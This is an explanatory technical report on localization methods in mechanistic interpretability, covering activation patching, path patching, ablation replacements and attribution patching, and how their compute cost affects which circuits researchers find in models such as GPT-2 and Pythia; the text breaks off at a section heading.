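# How the cost of localization methods shapes which mechanisms researchers find in language models

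## Background: what localization is and how its cost is counted

Localization is the search for the internal parts of a neural network that cause a given behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a trained model's outputs through the computations inside it. For language models the behaviour is usually narrow, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly or preferring "she" to "he" after the word "nurse". The most direct test is to alter one part, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. This requires a separate run for each part, and a large model has billions of parts at the finest level of division. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects instead of measuring them, or test only some of the parts, and either choice can change which parts they find.

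### Components and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

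A layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of neurons, often thousands of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described how the blocks fit together. Each one takes its input from a running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output back to that sum. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, then

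$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The attention term is a sum with one term per head. A researcher can therefore easily replace one head's term without changing the others, and can treat any later part of the model as directly connected to any earlier one.

In this report, a component is any part that a researcher can test in this way: a block, a head, a neuron, or a feature from a sparse dictionary. An activation is the value a component takes on a particular input. A sparse dictionary is a separately trained model that rewrites activations as a few active features. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour.

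### The running example: indirect object identification

The best-studied circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

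Their main metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric more than the alternatives. A component that raises both names equally, perhaps because it signals that a name should come next, doesn't change the difference. The metric also detects partial effects that don't change the top answer.

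Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 heads. In outline, duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before, S-inhibition heads use this signal to make later heads attend less to "John", and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier circuit work provides a comparison.

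### The effect of patching one component

Activation patching needs two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is the same except for a change that alters the answer. For IOI, a researcher might change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, or use three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to"), which leaves no right answer.

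The model first processes both prompts while the researcher stores the activations. It then processes one of them again, but this time the researcher overwrites a single component's activation with its value from the other prompt and lets everything after it recompute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of component $n$ as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{corrupted}}))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

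where $M(x)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the metric, and the arrow stands for overwriting. If the logit difference drops from 3.56 to 2.56 when a researcher overwrites one head, that head's effect is −1. Researchers average this over many prompt pairs and rank the components by absolute size.

Patching only reveals the effects of what differs between the two prompts. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", both prompts still repeat a name, so a head that only detects repetition will look irrelevant. The three-name prompt has no repeated name, so patching with it can reveal such a head.

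The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In the standard example, a drug causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them also affects their health. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured how much of the resulting shift between "he" and "she" passed through particular neurons. On a related set of pronoun sentences, ten attention heads in GPT-2 small together had as large an effect as all 144.

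Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the approach to facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They added random noise to the tokens naming a subject, such as the Space Needle, and then restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points. The IOI study followed later that year and traced a behaviour from input to output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, then described the workflow these studies shared. Researchers choose a behaviour with a dataset and a metric, choose the units, and patch repeatedly until only the parts that matter remain.

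### Noising and denoising

The formula above puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. Researchers call this noising, and it tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Meng and colleagues went the other way and put clean activations into a corrupted run. That is denoising, and it tests whether the component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale the denoising effect so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

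$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $LD$ is the logit difference. Intermediate scores need careful interpretation because a patch can score 0.5 by destroying all information about the names. With the two-name corruption, the logit difference runs from roughly −3.56 to 3.56, and such a patch brings it to 0, the midpoint. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the logits of the individual answers.

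Their toy circuits show that noising and denoising can find different components. Suppose component C gives the right output only when A and B both supply the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the output, so noising finds both. Denoising only one of them doesn't restore the output, because the other is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, denoising either component restores the output, but noising either leaves it intact because the other still works. Running both directions takes roughly twice the compute, but a researcher who runs only one can miss both A and B.

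Ablation is the broader term for removing a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Wang and colleagues found that setting contributions to zero gave noisy results, so they used averages over three-name sentences instead.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Patching tests one component at a time. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which is called faithfulness. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads outside their circuit, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

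Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for localization methods, define faithfulness as a ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. The ratio $f$ can exceed 1 because GPT-2 small has heads that lower the logit of the right name, and a circuit that omits them can have a larger logit difference than the full model. The benchmark therefore computes $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and reports both the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when circuits perform better, and the area between the curve and 1, which is larger when circuits depart from the full model in either direction. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition that also scored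 circuits by the area under this curve.

A faithfulness score such as 87% depends on how the researcher ablates the model as well as on the circuit itself. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including which unit to ablate, what value to replace it with and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

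A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model contains two separate circuits that each do the whole job, either one alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only one misses half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore define completeness by requiring that, for every subset $K$ of the circuit, performance be similar whether $K$ is removed from the circuit or from the full model. Their circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads showed no serious gap. A greedy search, which built up the worst subset it could find one component at a time, found gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Whether the circuit appeared complete therefore depended on which subsets they tested.

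### Counting the cost

The basic unit of compute is the forward pass, one run of the model from prompt to output. A backward pass runs in the opposite direction to compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each activation changed slightly. It takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes. *PatchLens* (2026) explains for non-specialists that a single patching experiment uses two prompts and three forward passes. A sweep over many components can reuse the first two passes, so exact patching of $n$ components on $p$ prompt pairs takes $p(n+2)$ forward passes.

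The choice of unit determines $n$. The table gives the number of patched runs for GPT-2 small with 500 prompt pairs. Zhang and Nanda also averaged their IOI results over 500 prompts. The count of connections comes from Conmy and colleagues.

| Unit | Number in GPT-2 small | Patched runs for 500 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP blocks | 24 | 12,000 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 72,000 |
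| Connections between components | about 32,000 | about 16 million |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | about 18 million |

Testing each token position separately multiplies these figures again. GPT-2 small is also tiny compared with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model in which Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing each activation would take a separate forward pass. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the same effects, takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, regardless of the number of components.

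Some methods need training first. Researchers must train a new mask for each task, optimising it to keep few connections while preserving the behaviour. A sparse dictionary takes a lot of compute to train, but researchers can reuse it for many behaviours, so the compute per question depends on how many questions they have. Memory can also be a limit. Mueller and colleagues could not fit their mask-training method in memory for the larger models in their benchmark.

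### Where cost could change the findings

The amount of compute required influences which units researchers choose to study, even before the first run. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units and refining from there. Vig and colleagues selected neurons in sets of 96 "for computational reasons". Miller and colleagues didn't test complete paths from input to output, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. It is unclear whether finer units would have revealed a different mechanism or only split the same one into effects too small to notice.

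When there are millions of candidate components, researchers often rank them all with an estimate that takes little compute, then run exact patching only on the top of the list. Kramár and colleagues call the exact step verification. It identifies components that the estimate overrated, but it misses false negatives, which are components that matter but rank too low to be tested. This leaves open how many false negatives there are and whether they share features that would let a researcher predict them.

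Testing components jointly takes far more runs than testing them singly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Single tests can also mislead, even when they are exact. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the IOI task well when they removed any one MLP block after the first, but failed when they removed all of those blocks together. Some heads in the same model take over when others stop working, which lowers the measured effect of the heads they replace. A gradient method that exactly reproduced single-component patching would have the same error. How much of what localization misses is due to the gradient approximation, and how much to testing one component at a time?

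The compute budget also limits how many prompts and models researchers can test. Zhang and Nanda used exact patching on single heads, with probability as the metric, and compared two kinds of corruption. Swapping a name identified one of the three name mover heads and neither of the two duplicate token heads. Random noise identified no name mover heads and one duplicate token head. Running both corruptions doubles the compute, and neither came close to identifying the full circuit.

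Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching of connections only on GPT-2 small and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, and on fewer examples than the other methods because it was slow. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.49 on the distance measure, where 0 is best, against 0.15 for the gradient estimate it should have beaten. They suggest that the small number of examples may be one reason. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters. Findings from short prompts with one-word answers have yet to be tested on the models and behaviours that a safety audit would examine.

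## Exact patching and ablation sweeps

A sweep applies activation patching to every component in turn. The researcher stores the activations from both prompts, then patches one component, reruns the model, and records the change in the metric. They remove that patch before moving on to the next component. The number of forward passes is therefore close to the number of components times the number of prompt pairs. For GPT-2 small and 100 prompt pairs, that means 14,400 patched runs for the heads and about 3.7 million for the MLP neurons.

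Patching each token position separately in a large model takes far more compute. At a thousand forward passes per second, a sweep over the 2.7 billion neuron activations that Kramár and colleagues count in Chinchilla would take a month for one prompt pair and more than eight years for 100. A patched run is identical to the clean run until it reaches the patched component, so starting from a stored intermediate state avoids recomputing the earlier layers, but on average this only halves the arithmetic.

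### What a fixed budget buys

A researcher who has enough compute for 100,000 patched runs and wants to use 100 prompt pairs can test 1,000 components. That covers all 144 heads at six token positions each, but less than 3% of the neurons. Testing every neuron would leave fewer than three prompt pairs for each, too few to average out the peculiarities of particular sentences. Heads and whole layers are therefore the obvious choice, and any mechanism made of MLP neurons then appears only as an effect of the layer that contains them.

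Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and left the MLP blocks to future work, although the model couldn't do the task without them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models recover from corrupted inputs, patches groups of token positions together, at every fifth layer plus the second-to-last, "for computational efficiency". If the effect changes between two tested layers, the results don't show which layer in between is responsible.

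### Path patching

Activation patching measures a head's total effect on the output, without distinguishing whether the head acts directly or through later components. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It measures how much a sender head affects the output through its direct connection to a chosen receiver. The receiver may be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of a later head. Queries and keys determine where that head attends, and values determine what it copies.

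The procedure takes four forward passes. The first two store activations for the original IOI sentence and for a version with three unrelated names. The third runs the original sentence with the sender set to its value from the three-name version and every other head frozen at its original value. MLP blocks are recomputed, and the researcher records the resulting input to the receiver. The fourth runs the original sentence again, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded value and recomputing everything after it.

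Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, averaging their results over more than 200 prompt pairs. They first patched the paths that lead directly to the logits and found the three name mover heads, along with two heads that lower the correct name's logit. They then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads.

Testing connections takes more computation than testing components because there are many more of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. Each pair needs its own third and fourth pass, so testing all of them on 200 prompt pairs would take 3.8 million passes, compared with 28,800 patched runs for the heads alone. Testing queries, keys and values separately would triple the 3.8 million. Researchers avoid most of these passes by working backwards, testing only senders to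 receivers they have already identified. However, they then miss any head that acts only through receivers they have rejected.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of complete paths from input to output. At each block, information can pass through or skip past along the residual stream, so GPT-2 small's 24 blocks give about 16.8 million paths before counting separate heads and token positions. The researcher names the paths that should matter instead of testing each one. The method then gives every path its own copy of the input, using the original prompt for the named paths and a different prompt for all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output barely changes.

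This tests a whole hypothesis at once, but a researcher has to come up with it first. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues started with the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the paths in that account explained only 28% of the two induction heads' effect on the model's prediction loss. The researchers used attention patterns and the tokens on which the hypothesis failed to guide them in adding more paths, which raised this to 73.5%.

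### Pruning before path patching

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduce the number of heads before path patching begins. They borrow from pruning, a family of methods for shrinking models by removing parts that contribute little. Their procedure, Accelerated Path Patching, has four steps:

1. An existing pruning method called FLAP scores each head from its weights and its activations on clean prompts, and removes the low scorers.
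2. A contrastive version scores each head from the difference between its clean and corrupted activations, and again removes the low scorers.
3. The researchers merge the two sets of surviving heads.
4. They run automated path patching on the merged set only.

The pruning removed 56% of heads on average, and the whole procedure was 60% to 93% faster than path patching on the full model. The speedup can exceed 56% because removing a head removes both a sender and a receiver, so keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 19% of the sender-receiver pairs.

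The amount the pruning discards varies widely. The table compares circuits from full path patching with those from the accelerated version. Performance is the share of the original logit difference that each circuit retains.

| Model and task | Heads in circuit (full / accelerated) | Share of full circuit's heads recovered | Performance (full / accelerated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 21 / 19 | 86% | 97% / 82% |
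| GPT-2 large, IOI | 193 / 92 | 48% | 93% / 68% |
| GPT-2 large, gendered pronouns | 73 / 23 | 34% | 74% / 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induction | 10 / 6 | 40% | 68% / 65% |

For IOI in GPT-2 large, the merged set contained only 53% of the heads in the full circuit. Pruning therefore removed most of the missing heads before any causal test, and the later path patching couldn't recover them. On the pronoun task, the accelerated circuit lacks about two thirds of the full circuit's heads but performs slightly better, so a researcher who checked only performance wouldn't notice that any were missing.

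The procedure is more likely to miss some kinds of heads than others. The contrastive score is close to zero for a head that behaves the same way on both prompts, such as a previous token head, which always attends to the token before the current one. The IOI circuit includes such heads. FLAP's original score can keep them, but it depends on the size of weights and activations, so a head with small activations and a large influence downstream could score low on both. Heads that contribute only after others stop working (a form of self-repair) could also score low on both. The procedure also leaves out MLP blocks.

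The recovery figures use the circuit from full path patching as the ground truth, but that circuit depends on two thresholds for including a head. By varying these thresholds, Andersen and colleagues obtained circuits of 13 to 115 heads for IOI in GPT-2 small.

### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers must also choose a replacement value for a sweep, and exact runs with different values can rank the same components differently. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can damage the output. Deletion removes information that the model was using, and only this damage reflects what the component was contributing. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or gives later components a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

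Each common replacement carries some risk of spoofing:

- **Zero ablation** removes everything, including any constant output that later components rely on. Zero may also be far from any value the component normally takes.
- **Mean ablation** removes what varies across a reference set of prompts and keeps what they have in common. Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name sentences because every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have preserved that clue.
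- **Resample ablation** uses the component's activation on another randomly chosen prompt. The value is a normal one for that component, but it may contradict what the other components are representing.
- **Counterfactual ablation** takes the value from a matched prompt, as activation patching does. Most tokens stay the same, which limits the contradictions, but someone has to design a suitable match for every task.

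Li and Janson's alternative, optimal ablation, replaces component $A$ with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the normal output, $M_A(X,a)$ is the output with $A$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. The constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so the replacement deletes all the information $A$ carried about it. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. Li and Janson conclude that any additional damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must be spoofing.

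They compared the methods on IOI, measuring the effect of each attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small:

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's effect as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.83 | 33% |
| Resample | 0.83 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 89% |
| Optimal | 0.91 | 100% |

For the median component, zero ablation gave an effect about nine times as large as optimal ablation did. If the excess is spoofing, a zero-ablation sweep mostly measures damage caused by the ablation itself. Optimal ablation, however, uses a constant fitted to the task's prompts, which can preserve whatever they all share, including the fact that a name is repeated. A component that supplies only this shared information may therefore look unimportant.

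The choice of ablation method also changes judgements about circuits. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, Li and Janson found circuits with fewer connections than Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit and 84% to 85% lower loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss, which makes the hand-built circuit look close to the best available. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required larger circuits than mean ablation to maintain performance. Some components may therefore be in a circuit because of the ablation method.

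Zhang and Nanda provide more direct evidence that replacements disrupt the model's normal operation. On ordinary IOI prompts, name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When they added random noise to the second mention of the subject, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. Noise also made one head that helps with the task appear to harm it.

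A less disruptive replacement doesn't always give a more complete answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it usually continues with another number. Corrupting the input to one head with noise lowered the probability of a number from 88% to 82.5%, and doing the same to another head lowered it to 84%. Patching in activations from a prompt with a different number left it at 88%. These heads plausibly detect that the preceding token is a number, which is true of both prompts and would explain why patching didn't reveal them. Path patching flagged fewer heads overall than noise did, and without a known right answer, the researchers couldn't say which set was more accurate.

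The choice of replacement can even affect how small a component is worth testing. Li and Janson repeated the factual recall experiments on GPT-2 XL using a trained constant instead of noise on the subject tokens. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Single layers also gave usable results with the constant, as layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered over 8%.

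Optimal ablation takes more compute per component because it finds each constant by gradient descent. For circuits, the best constants also depend on which other components are ablated. Li and Janson therefore couldn't use it with search methods that test many candidate circuits in turn, such as ACDC, and instead trained the constants together with the circuit.

### Patching several components at once

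Kramár and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the number of runs while still intervening on the model. The first divides components into blocks, patches each block as a unit, and then tests each member of the blocks with the largest effects. For example, GPT-2 small's neurons divide into 192 blocks of 192. Ranking the blocks takes 192 runs per prompt pair, and testing every neuron in the top ten blocks takes another 1,920, for a total of about 6% of a full sweep. Larger blocks take fewer runs to rank but leave more irrelevant neurons to test in each chosen block.

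Hierarchical search, the second method, groups blocks into larger blocks and splits only those with large effects. If only one neuron mattered and neurons didn't interact, repeated halving would find it in around 30 runs. Both methods can miss neurons whose effects cancel. If one neuron in a block raises the logit difference by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the block scores zero and its neurons may never be tested separately. Kramár and colleagues assign neurons to blocks at random, so reshuffling would probably separate such a pair, but it would require another search.

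*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a related problem with using bisection to find the smallest number of top-ranked components whose removal changes the model's prediction. Bisection needs far fewer ablations than trying every number, but it assumes that once the prediction has changed, removing more components won't change it back. That assumption failed because each removal alters what the remaining components compute.

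The third method patches random subsets. Each run includes every component independently with probability $p$ and records the effect of patching all the included ones together. The estimate for component $n$ is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \bar{I}_{\,n \in \eta} - \bar{I}_{\,n \notin \eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the subset. Every run contributes to the estimate for every component, so the number of runs no longer has to match the number of components. The other members of each subset add noise, which more runs average out.

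The estimate matches single-component patching if effects add up, meaning that patching a subset has the same effect as the sum of patching its members separately. Kramár and colleagues also work out what happens when pairs interact. Let $\sigma_{nn'}$ be the extra effect of patching $n$ and $n'$ together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. Whenever a subset contains $n$, it also contains $n'$ with probability $p$, so the expected estimate is

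$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{I}(n)] = I(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

A small $p$ keeps the bias low, but few subsets then contain any given component. With $p = 0.01$, only about 10 in 1,000 runs include it. The bias can also help reveal components that single-component patching misses. Suppose either of two heads can do a job alone, so that patching one has no effect and patching both lowers the logit difference by 3. Single-component patching gives each head a score of 0. Random subsets with $p = 0.5$ give each a score of −1.5, which at least shows that the heads matter.

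Interactions between coarse components can be large. When Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as when they restored the same layers one at a time and summed the effects. Restoring neighbouring layers together may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them, or the layers may carry out a computation that none can do alone.

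Kramár and colleagues recommend blocks for a single prompt pair, where the results are easy to interpret, and random subsets for a large set of prompts. Each random run can use a new prompt pair, so the runs average over both prompts and subsets, whereas block searches take more compute with every prompt pair added. In their tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, all three methods outperformed patching components one by one, and gradient estimates did better still.

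*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses random ablations to pursue a stricter goal, which is to divide a model's weights into subcomponents so that any combination of the unimportant ones could be ablated without changing the output. Testing every combination would take too many forward passes, so the method samples them at random. Sampling estimates the effect of a typical combination well but can miss rare harmful ones, as it did when Wang and colleagues tested the completeness of the IOI circuit.

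## Attribution patching and the components it underrates

Blocks and random subsets reduce the number of patched runs, but many remain. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a single gradient calculation, which gives an estimate for every component at once. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda introduced it as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests. He found it accurate for small parts of a model, such as attention heads, and poor for large ones.

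### The estimate as a first-order expansion

Suppose a researcher runs the clean prompt and overwrites the activation of one component, $n$, with some value $v$. The metric is then a function of that value:

$$f(v) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x_{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow v)\big)$$

Let $a$ be the component's clean activation, $a'$ its corrupted activation, and $\delta = a' - a$ the difference. Activation patching measures $f(a') - f(a)$ by rerunning the model. A Taylor expansion writes the same quantity in terms of the derivatives of $f$ at the clean activation:

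$$f(a + \delta) - f(a) = \nabla f(a)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(M(x_{\text{clean}}))}{\partial n}$$

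Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the metric. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and changes from (0.5, 2.0) to (1.5, 1.0), and the gradient of the logit difference is (−0.3, 0.4). The estimate is −0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.7, so patching should lower the logit difference by 0.7.

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients for all components, because backpropagation computes the derivatives for later activations on its way to the earlier ones. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, each prompt pair takes the equivalent of four forward passes. Nanda calculates that exact patching of every head in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 runs, about 30,000 times as much compute. For the neurons of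 GPT-2 small and 500 prompt pairs, attribution patching replaces 18 million patched runs with the equivalent of 2,000 forward passes. The same approximation works for connections between components, where researchers call it edge attribution patching.

Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt, which approximates noising, while Nanda takes it on the corrupted prompt, which approximates denoising. The two estimates would have the same size if $f$ were a straight line, but they can differ widely when $f$ curves.

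Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates across prompt pairs. If they averaged the signed values, a component that raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half would score zero. They found that effects often change sign between IOI prompts.

The estimates are also additive. An attention layer's estimate is the sum of its heads' estimates, which makes it easy to narrow a search from a layer to a head to a single position. But like the single-component test it approximates, the method can't detect interactions between components.

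### Saturation

Attribution patching can also miss components that exact patching would find. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes, and the first is a flat region in a nonlinear function.

An attention head computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores to attention weights with a softmax function. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is that token's score relative to the others. Suppose the score is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The token's attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope of the sigmoid at 8 is 0.000335, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.000335 × 10 = 0.00335, which is more than 260 times too small.

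At a score of −2 the slope is 0.105, so a gradient taken on the corrupted prompt predicts a change of 1.05 where the true change is 0.88. This mild overestimate would keep the component near the top of the list. Taking the gradient on the corrupted prompt doesn't help if the curve is flat at both ends. For a score that moves from 8 to −8, either gradient predicts a change of about 0.005, although the weight falls from almost 1 to almost 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once the score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is about 8 for a weight of 0.0003.

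When Kramár and colleagues plotted exact ranks against estimated ranks in a 12-billion-parameter model, they found many pronounced false negatives, especially among queries and keys. Many of these were queries and keys that changed the attention weights a lot when patched, as saturation would predict. Nanda, by contrast, found good agreement for queries and keys on IOI in GPT-2 small. One possible reason is that the name mover heads there put only a little over half of their attention on the right name, where the sigmoid is close to its steepest. IOI may therefore be an easy test for the method. A gradient is most likely to underrate heads that switch completely from one token to another, even though these would be simpler to interpret.

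MLP neurons have a flat region too, because their activation function is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. Kramár and colleagues avoid it by defining the component as the neuron's value after the activation function. Exact patching gives the same result either way, but attribution patching's estimate improves because the remaining computation is closer to linear.

### Cancellation

A component's total effect is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the indirect effect becomes −0.9975 and the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

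A 5% underestimate of the indirect part would instead give a total of 0.0975, about twice the true value, so only some components with opposing routes become false negatives. Self-repair produces opposing routes because later components make up for part of what an earlier one contributed.

Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect to test whether cancellation explained the false negatives they saw. This ratio is 20 in the example above. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median was 0.77. They looked at the three worst false negatives that improved when they disrupted the cancellation. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes. This supports the explanation, but three neurons are too few to show how common the problem is.

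Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt pair, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem. Saturation may not average out, because a head that attends decisively on every prompt is saturated on all of them.

### Why false negatives are harder to fix

A researcher who ranks GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons by attribution patching might verify the top 200 with exact patching. This would identify any unimportant neurons on the list, using one patched run per prompt pair for each neuron, but it would miss an important neuron ranked 5,000th. The researcher would have to verify 5,000 neurons to reach that one, and the first 200 results wouldn't show that it is there. Ruling out every false negative would require exact patching of every neuron, which attribution patching was meant to avoid.

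When the number of verifications is fixed, enough false positives can keep an important component from being checked. But some false positives are informative. Nanda noticed that the estimate can flag backup heads, which compensate when a name mover head stops working. Exact patching can show almost no effect for such a head because the model compensates fully, so verification would discard it.

### The Pythia study

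Kramár and colleagues tested how well the shortlist works on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. At each token position, they treated each neuron and each head's query, key, value and output as a component. Their metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token.

They compared methods by the cost of verified recall. This is the number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates and then verify components in order of estimated size, until the $K$ components with the largest true effects have all been measured. A single bad false negative can dominate this measure. Suppose the five most important components have estimated ranks 1, 2, 4, 5 and 900. Finding the first four takes only five verifications, but finding all five takes 900, plus the small number of forward passes needed to compute the estimates. A researcher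 who knew the true order would need five verifications for the full set.

The study used three kinds of prompts:

- **Clean pairs** differed in one relevant respect. One asked for the country of Barcelona, with Beijing as the corrupted city, and another was an IOI sentence.
- **A random pair** combined two unrelated passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text.
- **Distributions** contained many pairs. One had 120 IOI pairs built from six names, and the other had 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

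On the clean pairs, attribution patching beat the methods based on patched runs. It was only somewhat less effective on the random pair, so its success doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. It also performed well on the distributions.

Kramár and colleagues then relaxed the target from all of the most important components to 90% of them, and found that false negatives were a small minority on the clean pairs with AtP\*, their corrected version of attribution patching. The plain estimate did worse on queries and keys.

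The study is also limited because it scored the ranking of components, not the size of the estimates, and didn't check whether the top components matched circuits that people had worked out by hand. On IOI, the corrected method looked notably worse when the researchers judged it against denoising effects, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Even a small minority of components can include one that a circuit depends on.

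### Errors from the rest of the network

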